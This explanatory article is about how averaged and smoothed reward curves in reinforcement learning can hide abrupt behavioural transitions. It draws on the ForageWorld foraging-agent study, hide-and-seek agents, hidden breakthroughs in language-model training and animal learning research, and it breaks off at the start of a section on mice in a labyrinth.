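# Staged skill learning and abrupt behaviour changes that reward curves hide in reinforcement learning

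## What does a reward curve show, and what is a behavioural transition?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called the agent, to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward later. Researchers usually follow training on a reward curve, which plots average reward against training time. A rising curve shows that the agent is earning more reward, but does not show how. An agent can change its behaviour within a short stretch of training while the curve climbs smoothly or stays flat.

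Such changes raise three questions: why average reward hides them, how researchers can detect and date them, and what an abrupt change near one point in training implies about how the agent learns. Answering them requires a few terms and an understanding of how the reward curve is calculated.

### An agent that must find food and water

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduces ForageWorld, a simulated world built to study foraging. It is roughly a square grid with scattered patches of food, lakes of water and roaming predators. The grid measures 96 by 96 cells, and the agent sees only a window of 9 by 11 cells around itself. At each timestep it takes one action, such as moving a cell, eating, drinking or sleeping. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick each action. The policy is a neural network with about 6.5 million adjustable numbers,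 mostly called weights, and training means changing those numbers.

The reward in ForageWorld depends on four levels: health, food, water and energy. Each level contributes +1 if it is above 5 (half its maximum), −1 if it is below 5, and 0 at exactly 5. The environment adds 1 to the sum and multiplies the result by 0.1. An agent with all four levels above 5 therefore earns 0.5 per timestep, and an agent with all four below 5 earns −0.3. An agent with one level below 5 and the other three above earns 0.3, whichever level is low.

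An episode is one run through the task. In ForageWorld, it begins in a newly generated arena and ends when the agent dies or after 100,000 timesteps. The return is the total reward the agent collects over the episode. If the agent keeps all four levels up for 600 timesteps and then spends 200 with its water too low, it has collected 600 × 0.5 + 200 × 0.3 = 360.

Many algorithms discount later rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the textbook form of the return from time *t* as *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a single reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so discounting favours reaching rewards sooner. The discount factor also sets how far ahead rewards matter to the agent, which is on the order of 100 timesteps at 0.99, the value used in the foraging study. Some researchers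 discount only inside the learning algorithm. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) advises them to report the undiscounted return, in which case the plot shows a slightly different quantity from the one the algorithm maximises.

A training step is one update of the policy and covers many timesteps. The foraging study used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. In each PPO iteration, 1,024 copies of the environment run in parallel for 64 timesteps each, and the algorithm then adjusts the weights using the resulting 65,536 timesteps of experience. The full training run of 3 billion timesteps takes about 45,800 iterations. A long episode can span many iterations, so an agent that survives for 6,400 timesteps during training acts under 100 slightly different policies.

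To test a policy cleanly, researchers save a copy of it during training, called a checkpoint, and run it later with its weights fixed. They also train more than one agent, each from a different seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices. The seed affects both the agent's initial weights and its later experience. Patterson and colleagues compare the algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and each trained agent to an individual animal. Their own agents differed widely even though all were trained by the same algorithm on the same simple maze.

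### From single rewards to a curve

A single agent's reward curve is jagged, and each jump corresponds to something the agent did. Patterson and colleagues plot one agent learning a maze in which the only reward is 1 at the goal, discounted by 0.99 per step. The curve starts just below 0.2 because the agent stumbled on the goal in under 200 steps. It then stays at zero for a while because the next episode took so long that its return was effectively zero. It ends between 0.84 and 0.86, once the agent reliably reaches the goal in 15 to 17 steps.

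Published curves go through several more operations, the first of which is averaging over episodes. With a thousand environments running in parallel, many episodes finish at about the same time, and the plotted point is their average return. Some researchers plot the return the agent earned while gathering training experience, including its random exploratory actions. Others pause training, switch exploration off and average the return over test episodes, which Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues (2024), in *Open RL Benchmark*, consider the more precise evaluation. On the horizontal axis, older papers counted policy updates, while the norm now is to count interactions with the environment.

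Averaging over seeds then hides how individual agents behave. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each possible action, on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. The average final return was about −425. The most likely result for any one agent was about −450, and a minority reached about −250, so the average describes neither group. In a smaller set of 50 runs, they found that the median agent's learning curve was considerably more erratic than the mean curve. Huang and colleagues, who collected the full records of some 25,000 training runs, say that unusual ruptures in learning are seldom published, either because researchers leave them out or because they are "erased by the averaging process".

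The number of seeds also matters, and it is often small because each seed requires a full training run. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, plots the same training curves averaged over 3 seeds and over 20. At 3 seeds, the confidence bands of the competing methods overlap for most of training, and the methods' ranking is unclear. The confidence interval, averaged over the benchmark's tasks, narrowed from about 90% at 2 seeds to 40% at 3 and 22% at 5, the number of seeds used for the curves in the foraging study.

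Most curves have a shaded band, whose meaning varies between papers. It may show the standard deviation, which measures how much the agents differ and does not shrink towards zero as runs are added. Or it may show a confidence interval for the mean, which does shrink and can be narrow even when individual agents differ widely. Huang and colleagues found several influential papers that had no band or did not explain it.

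The last operation is smoothing. A usual method is the exponential moving average, which *Quantum Optical Reinforcement Learning via Spectrum-Resolved Hong-Ou-Mandel Interference* (2026) applies to its learning curves in order to bring out the overall trend. Each smoothed value mixes the newest return with the previous smoothed value:

*S*ₜ = α*R*ₜ + (1 − α)*S*ₜ₋₁

A small α gives a smoother line that responds more slowly to changes. With α = 0.05, a return that suddenly doubles and stays there appears as a ramp that covers half the rise after 14 data points and nine-tenths of it after 45. Smoothing can also hide large fluctuations. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), which trained 50 seeds and tested each at 501 checkpoints, reports how much a single seed's test return varied over the last 20 checkpoints. The median standard deviation was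 between 5.1 and 21.0 points for its two DQN variants, depending on the variant and the task, and at most 0.6 for the paper's own method. Without the raw data, a reader would have trouble telling these cases apart, and Huang and colleagues note that most authors who smooth their curves give too little detail for anyone to reproduce the smoothing.

The main performance curves in the foraging study show a moving average of the mean over five seeds, with a band of one standard deviation. This is a good way to compare two algorithms, which is what reward curves are mainly used for, but it shows little about what any one agent was doing at, say, iteration 20,000.

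### Measuring behaviour as well as reward

For simple tasks, this loss of information hardly matters. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in a later account of the foraging work for general readers, give the example of the video game Pong, where an agent can only get a high score by returning the ball. In foraging, many strategies earn a decent reward, so the score does not identify which one the agent is using.

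The remedy is to measure behaviour directly with a behavioural panel, a set of measures of what the agent does, tracked together across checkpoints. For the food-and-water agent, Simmons-Edler and colleagues tracked how far it travelled from its starting point, how evenly it covered the arena, how often it made tools, how much time it spent in view of predators and how full it kept its stores of food and water.

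A behavioural transition is a change in several such measures over a period that is short relative to the whole training run. Requiring several measures reduces the risk of mistaking noise in one of them for a transition. There is no agreed threshold for "short". A change over 1,000 iterations would be quick in a run of 45,800 and slow in a run of 3,000. A stage is a period between transitions in which the behaviour keeps the same character.

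These definitions can be made exact in a small enough world. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on a grid with 121 open cells. They described each typical strategy as a region in the space of possible policies, and counted a strategy as present when the agent's policy came within a fixed distance of that region (15% of the largest possible). ForageWorld's range of possible policies is far too large to map this way, so a panel has to stand in for the full description.

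### Change across training and change within an episode

A trained agent can also change its behaviour without any update to its policy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues observed this when they tested the foraging agents in new arenas with the weights frozen. The agents first explored in loops, leaving the starting point and returning to it, with each loop covering a new direction. Once they had covered most of the arena, they switched to travelling more or less directly between food patches they had already found.

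The change was in the agent's memory. Its network is recurrent, so it carries a set of internal values (512 in the main version) from one timestep to the next, and these values reflect what the agent has encountered in the arena so far. Murphy makes the same distinction for agents in general, with the internal state changing at every observation and the learning algorithm changing the policy's parameters more slowly. The shift from exploring to revisiting comes from the faster changes in internal state. It happens again in each new arena, and a single checkpoint is enough to observe it.

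A behavioural transition here means a change in the policy over training, the slow process, so seeing one requires at least two checkpoints. If the agent from iteration 15,000 stays near its starting point in every test arena and the agent from iteration 25,000 ranges widely, the policy has changed in between. The word "phases" can cause confusion because the foraging study uses it for parts of an episode, while Elliott and colleagues use it for stretches of training. Training can also alter how behaviour changes within an episode, and the panel therefore measures distance from the starting point both early and late in an episode.

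### How much of a transition shows in reward

Some transitions are easy to see in a performance curve. In the mouse-and-cheese world, Elliott and colleagues plotted regret, the best achievable expected return minus the expected return of the current policy, so regret falls as expected return rises. In the run they illustrate, the agent at first moved up or left with equal probability wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the top-left region, where the cheese often lay, and passed through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. Regret stayed roughly level during each of these stages and dropped steeply between them. The conditions were unusually favourable because there were only 14,520 possible states, so Elliott and colleagues could calculate regret exactly and had no sampling noise to smooth away.

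Language models trained with reinforcement learning can show equally visible jumps. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that models from two families produced almost no successful answers on programming tasks for long periods, then improved abruptly. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives the same pattern mathematically for training on a mixture of easier and harder problems, where reward on the next harder level stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly until the model masters that level.

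At the other extreme, a new skill may leave no recognisable mark on the reward curve. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned 1 at each timestep when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers earned the opposite. Late in training, the seekers discovered that they could ride on top of a box into the hiders' shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box in place before the seekers could move. The number of locked boxes, which the researchers used to track this defence, rose while the hiders' reward kept falling. Baker and colleagues think the likely reason is that teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. If so, a curve for teams of three alone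 might have shown the improvement. A finding that a skill left no trace therefore applies only to the particular curve examined and the cases it averages over.

Some transitions fall between these extremes and appear in the reward curve only as a slight bend or modest gain that nobody would notice without knowing where to look. The main example is the foraging agents, whose behaviour shifted on several measures around iteration 20,000, a little before the middle of training. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the transitions they found as "only partially visible" in standard reward curves.

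## What happened to the foraging agents around iteration 20,000?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues devote one paragraph of their foraging study, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, to the change near iteration 20,000. They mainly asked whether an ordinary agent, with no built-in model of its world, could learn to remember places and plan routes. Most of their analysis therefore concerns agents late in training, and they give much less evidence about how those agents developed.

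### What it takes to survive in ForageWorld

ForageWorld is a modified version of Craftax, a benchmark for open-ended reinforcement learning. The agent starts each episode at the centre of a new map, where obstacles block its movement and its view. It eats cows, which appear at fixed spots and then wander. A map holds at most 108 cows, so an agent that depletes a patch has to leave and come back later. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also tried limits of 48 and 72, but chose 108 because it best balanced leaving patches against returning to them. Lakes stay in place and never run dry.

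Predators sometimes appear near the food, more often at night, and chase the agent when they can see it. The agent can make a sword to help it fight and a pickaxe to clear stone from its path. Sleep restores energy and sometimes health, but a sleeping agent cannot move. Starvation and extreme thirst drain health, and the agent dies when its health reaches zero. Even highly competent agents usually die before the 100,000-timestep limit.

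Written as a formula, the reward at each timestep is

*R* = 0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5))

where each sign term is the +1, −1 or 0 that a level contributes. If *k* of the four levels are above 5 and the rest are below, the bracket comes to 1 + *k* − (4 − *k*), or 2*k* − 3. The possible rewards are then:

| Levels above half | Reward per timestep |
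|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | −0.1 |
| 0 | −0.3 |

Under the reward formula, an agent needs only two of its four levels above the threshold to earn a positive reward, although Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that it needs all four. A mediocre forager that is always somewhat hungry and thirsty, but healthy and rested, therefore earns 0.1 per timestep for as long as it lives. An agent also can't sustain the maximum of 0.5 per timestep over a long life, because it can fall asleep only when its energy is below half.

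The formula has no term for distance travelled, tools or predators, so they affect the reward only through the four levels and how long the agent survives.

### The agent and its training

The agent's network encodes what the agent sees, its four levels and the items it carries. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) then combines this encoding with its 512 stored values at each timestep, using learned gates to set how much of the old content to keep. One output gives the probability of each action. Another estimates future reward, and PPO uses that estimate to calculate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

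A third output, which is less common, predicts the agent's current position relative to its starting point. Training penalises its squared error alongside the normal PPO objective. Simmons-Edler and colleagues added this output to encourage the network to represent space in a way they could interpret. They chose the penalty's small weight, 0.025, by trying several values and balancing foraging performance against the quality of the position signal.

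The agents needed memory. When their GRU was replaced with a network that had no memory, they performed much worse, often got trapped in small loops, and died much sooner. A network with 64 recurrent units also did much worse than the full one. A training run took 24 to 48 hours on a single graphics processor and typically covered hundreds of thousands of episodes. Since each run lasted 3 billion timesteps, the average life was between about 3,000 and 30,000 timesteps.

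### From fishing to travelling

Simmons-Edler and colleagues tracked the agents through training with seven kinds of measure. The right-hand column gives the changes they describe around iteration 20,000, about 1.3 billion timesteps into training.

| Measure | What it records | Change described |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the start, early and late in an episode | How far the agent ranges while exploring and while revisiting | Longer in both |
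| Tool-making | 1 if the agent made one tool, 2 if it made both | Sharp increase |
| Food and water levels | How full the agent keeps its stores | More strategic trade-offs between the two |
| Exposure to predators | Time spent in view of predators | Defence starts to improve gradually |
| Occupancy entropy | How evenly the agent spreads its time over the map | None specified |
| Variance of orientation | How much the agent's direction varies | None specified |
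| Spatial uncertainty | Error in the agent's predicted position, scaled by distance from the start | None specified |

Occupancy entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its time across the map. It is usually calculated by summing −*p* log₂ *p* over all cells, where *p* is the share of time the agent spends on a given cell. An agent that never leaves one cell scores 0 bits, one that divides its time equally among 16 cells scores 4, and one that divides it equally among all 9,216 cells of the map scores about 13.2.

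Before the change, the agents stayed still near the starting point for long periods, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues call a "fishing" strategy. The name suggests waiting for food to come within reach, which can work in ForageWorld because the cows wander. The strategy probably works best when a lake is close to the centre of the map, since water does not move.

Fishing seems to have kept agents alive for quite a while. Agents from about iteration 10,000 did not survive as long as later ones, so the researchers limited one comparison of agents' memory across training to timesteps 1,000 to 6,000 of each episode. The early agents must still have lived for thousands of timesteps often enough to supply the data, so they already had a workable strategy that earned reward.

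Around iteration 20,000, the agents began to travel much more, going farther from their starting point both when exploring a new map and when returning to places they had already found. They also made tools much more often and balanced food against water more strategically. Their defence against predators began to improve too, but slowly. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the shift abrupt and interpret it as the arrival of higher-level strategies.

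Several of these changes could have a common cause. An agent that starts to travel has to choose between a lake in one direction and cows in another, and it comes across more of the materials it needs for tools. An agent that lives longer also has more time to make a second tool and to end up far from its starting point. The agreement between measures is still good evidence that behaviour changed, but it is weaker evidence that the agents acquired several separate skills at the same moment.

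Simmons-Edler and colleagues analysed 7,978 decisions by five trained agents to return to one food patch rather than another. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor raises or lowers the odds of a choice. Agents most strongly preferred patches they had visited recently (a coefficient of −0.60 for time since the last visit) and patches where they had seen more cows (0.53). Past encounters with predators made them less likely to return to a patch, but this effect was much smaller (−0.09). These agents ate about once every 95 timesteps, drank about once every 29 and slept for roughly a quarter of the time. The regression covers only trained agents, so it does not show whether this way of choosing patches appeared at iteration 20,000 or developed later.

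### Were the early agents standing still or exploring?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues give two descriptions of early behaviour that are difficult to reconcile. In the main text, they describe early agents as fishing near the start, but in the caption to the behavioural panel, they write that early learning emphasises exploration and covering the arena, while later training refines predator avoidance, tool use and the control of food and water.

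The text and the caption conflict much less if they use "early" for different periods. In the text, it means before the shift, which comes about 44% of the way through training. If the caption's "early" means roughly the first half, it includes the sudden increase in travel. In both descriptions, agents then move little at first and much more by the middle of the run. The caption also mentions early gains in exploration, but exploration can increase and still be low. If an agent's typical distance from its starting point doubles from 5 cells to 10, it is exploring more but is still close to that point on a map 96 cells wide.

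The accounts of tool-making are harder to reconcile. In the text, tool-making jumps at the same time as travel, but in the caption it is part of the later refinement. Both could be right if the rate jumped and then kept rising, though Simmons-Edler and colleagues do not describe it that way. The caption may also be imprecise. Another of their captions reports a mild preference for patches where the agent had spent longer, but the regression coefficient is negative (−0.06), which indicates the opposite.

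In a third description, which introduces the result, Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that agents move from "undirected exploration" to structured strategies. Over a short period, undirected movement would keep an agent near its starting point, just as fishing would. An agent that takes each step in a random direction is typically about √*n* cells from its starting point after *n* steps, or about 20 cells after 400 steps. A real agent would get less far, because it spends some timesteps on other actions and sometimes runs into obstacles.

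They are still different behaviours, and an agent could well go through one before the other. It might begin by acting almost at random, then learn that waiting near the start is a decent way to survive, and only later learn to travel. This order would fit all three descriptions, but it is a guess. Testing it would require all the logged values of each agent's distance from the start and the randomness of its actions.

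### How confident the agents became

Simmons-Edler and colleagues measured the randomness of the agents' choices, as an average over training, using policy entropy. This uses the same formula as occupancy entropy, applied to the probabilities that the policy assigns to its possible actions. It is high when the agent is about equally likely to take any action and close to zero when it almost always picks the same action in a given situation. Entropy was high early in training and then declined, so the agents' choices became less random. The researchers describe the decline as progressive and do not report a break near iteration 20,000.

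They also tracked the cross-entropy between the agents' actions and the greedy choice, the action the policy rates most likely. They report that it was low at first and rose as entropy fell, and they take the rise as a further sign of confidence. This is puzzling, because the usual cross-entropy is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely action, and it should fall as the agent becomes more confident. With four equally likely actions, both entropy and cross-entropy are 1.39 (in natural-log units). If one action has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, entropy drops to 0.17 and cross-entropy to 0.03. This cross-entropy can never be larger than the entropy, so it cannot keep rising while entropy falls towards zero.

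A missing minus sign would explain the discrepancy. The researchers recorded the log probability of each action the agent took, which rises towards zero as a policy becomes more confident. They do not give a formula for their cross-entropy, so this explanation is a conjecture. The decline in entropy is a more reliable result, and it fits the general picture of agents that start out undirected. It reveals little about what the agents became confident in doing, since a policy can have low entropy while fishing or while travelling.

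The agents' memory also held more accurate information about their position later in training. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a linear model that uses the agent's 512 memory values to predict where the agent was, or will be, relative to its present position. In trained agents, the model beat a simple baseline up to 50 to 100 timesteps into the past and future. Its predictions were more accurate late in training than at about iteration 10,000, but a few checkpoints are not enough to tell whether accuracy improved suddenly at the time of the shift or gradually throughout training.

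### How strong is the evidence for an abrupt shift?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues do not say in the text how large the changes were, such as how much farther the agents travelled or how many more tools they made, and they do not report when each agent changed. Their performance curves average five seeds, but they do not state how many agents the behavioural panel covers. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether all the agents shifted at nearly the same iteration or whether a few early or late ones shaped the average. If five agents each change suddenly but at widely separated times, their average rises in small steps and looks gradual. A sharp change in the average therefore suggests that the agents changed close together, which would be a notable result and worth showing for each agent.

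The researchers also report no statistical test of abruptness, which would compare how well a sudden change and a steady rise fit the measurements. They logged behaviour every 2,048 iterations, or about 22 times in the whole run, which makes the data for such a test fairly sparse and limits how precisely anyone can date the shift.

Reward curves may hide the shift only partly. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write in their abstract that their methods uncover structure in learning that "would otherwise remain invisible", but in the section on training they describe the transitions as partially visible, and they do not measure how visible. According to a note in their table of settings, they began pruning, the removal of the network's smallest weights, at iteration 20,000 because the baseline agent was performing reasonably by then. This suggests that performance was clearly improving by this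 point.

Several measures in the study support a change of strategy around the middle of training, but the claim that the change was abrupt rests on the researchers' reading of their plots. Another group could check that claim, since Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe their toolkit as publicly available, and training five new agents at 48 hours each would take ten days on one graphics processor. Logging the panel more often and plotting each agent separately would answer most of the questions above.

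### Agents that could only see ahead

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained variants of the agent, and one appears to have made the change sooner. The standard agent sees about equally far in every direction. In this variant, it saw only the rows in front of it, as many animals mostly do, and had to turn to see beside or behind itself. These agents began ranging far from their starting point earlier in training than the standard ones, and they tended to search small areas more densely.

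Their performance also improved faster at first, perhaps because they had less visual input to process. The researchers write that by the end of training, similar scores concealed major differences in behaviour between the two kinds of agent. However, the behavioural data for the forward-looking agents cover only early and middle training. The data show that the two kinds of agent learned along different paths, but not whether they still behaved differently when their final scores were measured.

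The earlier start suggests that the timing of long-range travel depends on what the agent can see. A narrower view makes travelling and turning more useful for gathering information, and it could also make learning easier by simplifying the input. The experiment changed both at once, so it cannot separate their effects. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose using the forward view in later work on how limited senses affect behaviour.

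The effect of the position-prediction objective is less clear. Removing it lowered performance in large arenas but not in small ones, and the agent's position could no longer be read from its memory. The researchers write that movement patterns hardly changed. But Badman, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) reported in *ForageWorld*, a conference abstract from the same project, that agents trained to track their position explored more of the arena. The abstract does not give enough detail to tell whether the difference comes from the arenas, the agents or how the researchers measured exploration.

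In another variant, agents could not damage predators. They moved much like the standard agents and survived about as long, so Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly learned to avoid predators rather than fight them. If fighting contributes little to survival, an agent that suddenly starts making swords gains little reward from them, and its reward curve may barely move. The pickaxe could be more valuable because it opens up new routes, but none of the variants included agents without it.

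## Why can reward stay smooth while behaviour changes?

Average reward can stay smooth through a change of strategy for six main reasons. Some concern the reward itself, which may barely change when behaviour does. Others arise when researchers average and smooth the returns to draw a curve. Replotting the raw data undoes the averaging and smoothing, but it can't reveal a change that didn't affect the reward.

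### Different behaviours can earn the same reward

Under the ForageWorld formula, an agent short only of food and an agent short only of energy both earn 0.3 per timestep. An agent that switches from going hungry to going without sleep therefore changes its routine completely while its reward stays the same. The reward also doesn't depend on how far each level is from the threshold. An agent that starts refilling its food at 8 instead of 6 makes more trips to the cows but earns nothing extra while its food stays above 5.

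More behaviours can have the same reward once it is averaged over time. An agent that spends half its time with all four levels above the threshold and half with only two above it also averages 0.3. An episode's return depends on how long the agent survives as well, so 6,000 timesteps at an average reward of 0.5 and 10,000 at 0.3 both give a return of 3,000. A switch from the first to the second would leave the return unchanged, but a plot of survival time would show it immediately.

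Exact ties in reward are probably uncommon, because PPO keeps pushing the policy towards whatever earns more, but a near tie is enough to hide a transition. If waiting near the start earned 0.28 per timestep and travelling earned 0.30, a complete change of strategy would raise reward by 7%, which is easy to miss if reward varies more than that between seeds.

Equal reward can also hide differences inside the network. Simmons-Edler and colleagues pruned some agents, aiming to remove 90% of their weights, and these agents performed about as well as unpruned ones. But the researchers could work out an agent's position somewhat more accurately from the memory of the pruned networks than from that of the unpruned ones.

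### A skill that is rarely needed

Average reward weights each skill by how often the agent needs it. Suppose a danger comes up in 1% of episodes, and learning to escape it raises the return in those episodes by 100. The average over all episodes rises by 1. If returns have a standard deviation of 50, the average of 1,000 episodes has a standard error of 50/√1,000, or about 1.6, which is larger than the improvement.

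A researcher would need about 20,000 test episodes of each policy to tell the old one from the new one with reasonable confidence. With that many episodes, the difference of 1 is twice its standard error. If every test episode starts in the dangerous situation, a handful of episodes is enough to detect the gain of 100.

### An opponent that improves too

When one side's gain is the other side's loss, the two rewards always add up to zero and cannot both rise. The rating system used in chess gives a feel for how much progress this can hide. A player whose rating is *d* points above the opponent's has an expected score of

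1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Two equal players each have an expected score of 0.5. If both improve by 400 Elo points, their expected scores stay at 0.5 and their reward curves stay flat, even though either player would now have an expected score of 0.91 against the opponent's old version. If one player improves first, its reward rises and then falls back as the other catches up, but averaging over a long enough period removes this change too.

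In the hide-and-seek experiment, the hiders' reward kept falling even as they learned to lock the boxes. Researchers can detect some of this hidden progress by freezing an old opponent and testing every later checkpoint against it, but this reveals only the improvements that matter against that opponent. The foraging agents had no learning opponents, so if their reward curves hid changes in behaviour, the other causes must explain why.

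### Many small jumps can add up to a smooth rise

Suppose an agent's reward comes from 50 skills, each worth 2% of the final total, and the agent acquires one every 800 iterations. Total reward then climbs from zero to its maximum over 40,000 iterations in steps of 2%, and ordinary fluctuations in the return can easily hide a step of that size.

Even without noise, the steps in total reward merge as skills arrive closer together. Suppose a new skill arrives every 800 iterations, and each follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve that takes 800 iterations to go from 10% to 90% learned. The slope of the total then varies by about 20% above and below its average. With twice as many skills, each worth half as much and arriving every 400 iterations, the slope varies by less than 0.5%, and the total looks like a straight line.

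In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for jumps hidden in this way. They studied supervised learning, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or digit) in existing text. The model's loss is low when it gives the correct token a high probability. Training curves normally show the average loss over many tokens and are smooth for most of training.

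Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), splits this average in two ways. It follows the loss on each token separately, and it divides each change in that loss among different directions of movement in the space of the model's weights. A training step changes all the weights at once, but it can be broken into components along perpendicular directions, much as a walk can be broken into a distance north and a distance east. For a small step, the change in loss on an example *x* is approximately

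Σ ⟨*b*, ∇*L*(*x*)⟩ × ⟨*b*, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩

where the sum covers all the chosen directions *b*. The first factor is the slope of the loss along *b*, and the second is how far the weights θ moved along it. If the slope is −2 and the weights move 0.01, POLCA credits that direction with a change in loss of −0.02.

Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions in which the loss had the highest curvature, adding new ones at regular intervals during training. They also corrected for the curvature, but this made little difference. Summing the credits over time gave one curve per token and direction. They then clustered tokens whose curves had similar shapes, assuming that tokens that improve together along one direction depend on the same skill.

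They first tested POLCA on a small model with 9 million weights that learned to add two three-digit numbers. They already knew that one skill, carrying a 1 from one column to the next, might be hard to find. They compared POLCA with clustering on the ordinary loss curves and with Loss Change Allocation, an older method that attributes changes in loss to individual weights.

| How the loss is divided | Largest share of carries in any group | Groups whose sharpest bend comes late |
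|---|---|---|
| By token only, using the loss | 51% | 0% |
| By token only, using changes in the loss | 52% | 0% |
| By token and individual weight | 79% | 2% |
| By token and direction (POLCA) | 97% | 36% |

Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves mostly separated them by digit position but did not isolate those that involve a carry. With random digits, a carry reaches the tens column in 45% of additions and the hundreds column in about half, so groups based on position alone would contain about 50% carries. POLCA produced a group made up almost entirely of carries.

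"Late" here means after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. Kangaslahti and colleagues call a change after that step a hidden breakthrough. Their criterion finds the point where each curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. The 36% figure therefore shows that many groups changed late, but the evidence that they changed abruptly comes from the shapes of the plotted curves.

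The second test used a model with 40 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions the researchers kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. Another contained appositives, noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France". Along the same direction, the loss moved the opposite way for similar phrases that were not appositives, such as items in a list. These changes would partly cancel in an average over both groups, which is another way an average can stay smooth.

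For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues excluded the roughly half of tokens whose credited loss rose over training, so some shared decline in the remaining groups is unsurprising. They assigned the final descriptions by hand and worked only with small models, whose loss they could record every 20 training steps.

The results come from supervised training, so they support the argument about reward only by analogy. Supervised examples stay the same, whereas an agent that changes its policy also changes the situations it encounters. Its reward in one kind of situation may fall only because it now reaches harder cases. But staggered jumps add up the same way in any total, and some rewards are easy to split into parts. The ForageWorld reward, for example, could be plotted as four curves, one for each level.

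### Runs that jump at different times

Averaging over seeds produces the same effect. Suppose the reward in each run jumps from 0 to 1 at a single training step, and these steps are spread evenly from 10,000 to 30,000. At step 15,000, a quarter of the runs have jumped, so the expected average is 0.25. The expected average climbs in a straight line from 0 at step 10,000 to 1 at step 30,000, although no run has a reward between 0 and 1.

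If the shaded band shows the standard deviation across runs, a band that widens in the middle of a rise and narrows at the top suggests that the runs improved at different times. When half the runs are at 0 and half are at 1, the standard deviation is 0.5, the largest possible for values between 0 and 1. If all the runs climbed together, it would stay close to zero. Only the individual curves can show whether each run improved suddenly.

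Psychologists have known about this problem since at least the 1930s, when Krechevsky argued that valid information about behaviour comes only from studying the individual animal. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, describe how the field still came to rely on group averages, which made learning look slow and gradual. William Estes warned in 1956 that infinitely many different individual curves could produce the same mean curve. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* applies his warning to tasks where people or animals must discover a rule for sorting things into categories. If each participant discovers the rule suddenly but at a different time, the group average only reflects the changing share of participants who have found it.

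In 2004, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam surveyed data from several kinds of conditioning experiment and found that individual animals usually began responding more abruptly than theories of gradual learning predict. They attributed the gradual group curve to averaging across animals. Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, points out that averaging could reproduce the exact shape that gradual theories predict if each animal has the same chance of abruptly starting to respond on every trial. With a 2% chance per trial, half the animals have started after about 35 trials and nine-tenths after 114. The group average therefore rises quickly at first and then levels off, as each animal's own curve should if learning is gradual.

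Moore and Kuchibhotla suggest lining up the individual curves at the trial where each animal reaches a set standard, instead of at the start of training. They also argue that performance can lag behind knowledge. In one of their experiments, mice had to lick after one tone and hold back after another. Early in training, the mice told the tones apart better on occasional trials with no water available than on normal trials. Over-eagerness for the water, or a tendency to explore, may have masked what they knew. Random exploratory actions can likewise make a reinforcement learning agent's training return understate what it has learned.

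### Smoothing and long episodes

Smoothing makes a sudden change in reward look gradual, and with a simple moving average, a longer window spreads the change over more iterations. If reward doubles within 100 iterations and each plotted point averages the previous 2,000, the plotted rise takes 2,100 iterations. If reward instead drops to zero for 100 iterations and then recovers, the smoothed curve dips by only 5%.

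Averaging over a day's session also smooths out abrupt changes in animal data. If a mouse improves from 50% to 90% correct halfway through its third day, its scores for days two, three and four are 50%, 70% and 90%, which looks like steady progress. *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* tracked faster changes within sessions by estimating separate curves for 20 rodents with a 19-trial window. Most transitions took about 10 to 20 trials, and some happened almost from one trial to the next. Since the window was about as long as the typical transition, the method may have made some of them look slower than they were.

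Long episodes smooth a reward curve before anyone processes the data. A foraging agent that lived for 30,000 timesteps collected its return over about 470 PPO iterations. If its policy changed halfway through, its return included reward from both the old and the new behaviour. A plot of these returns would show even an instantaneous change as a ramp several hundred iterations long.

### Mice in a labyrinth

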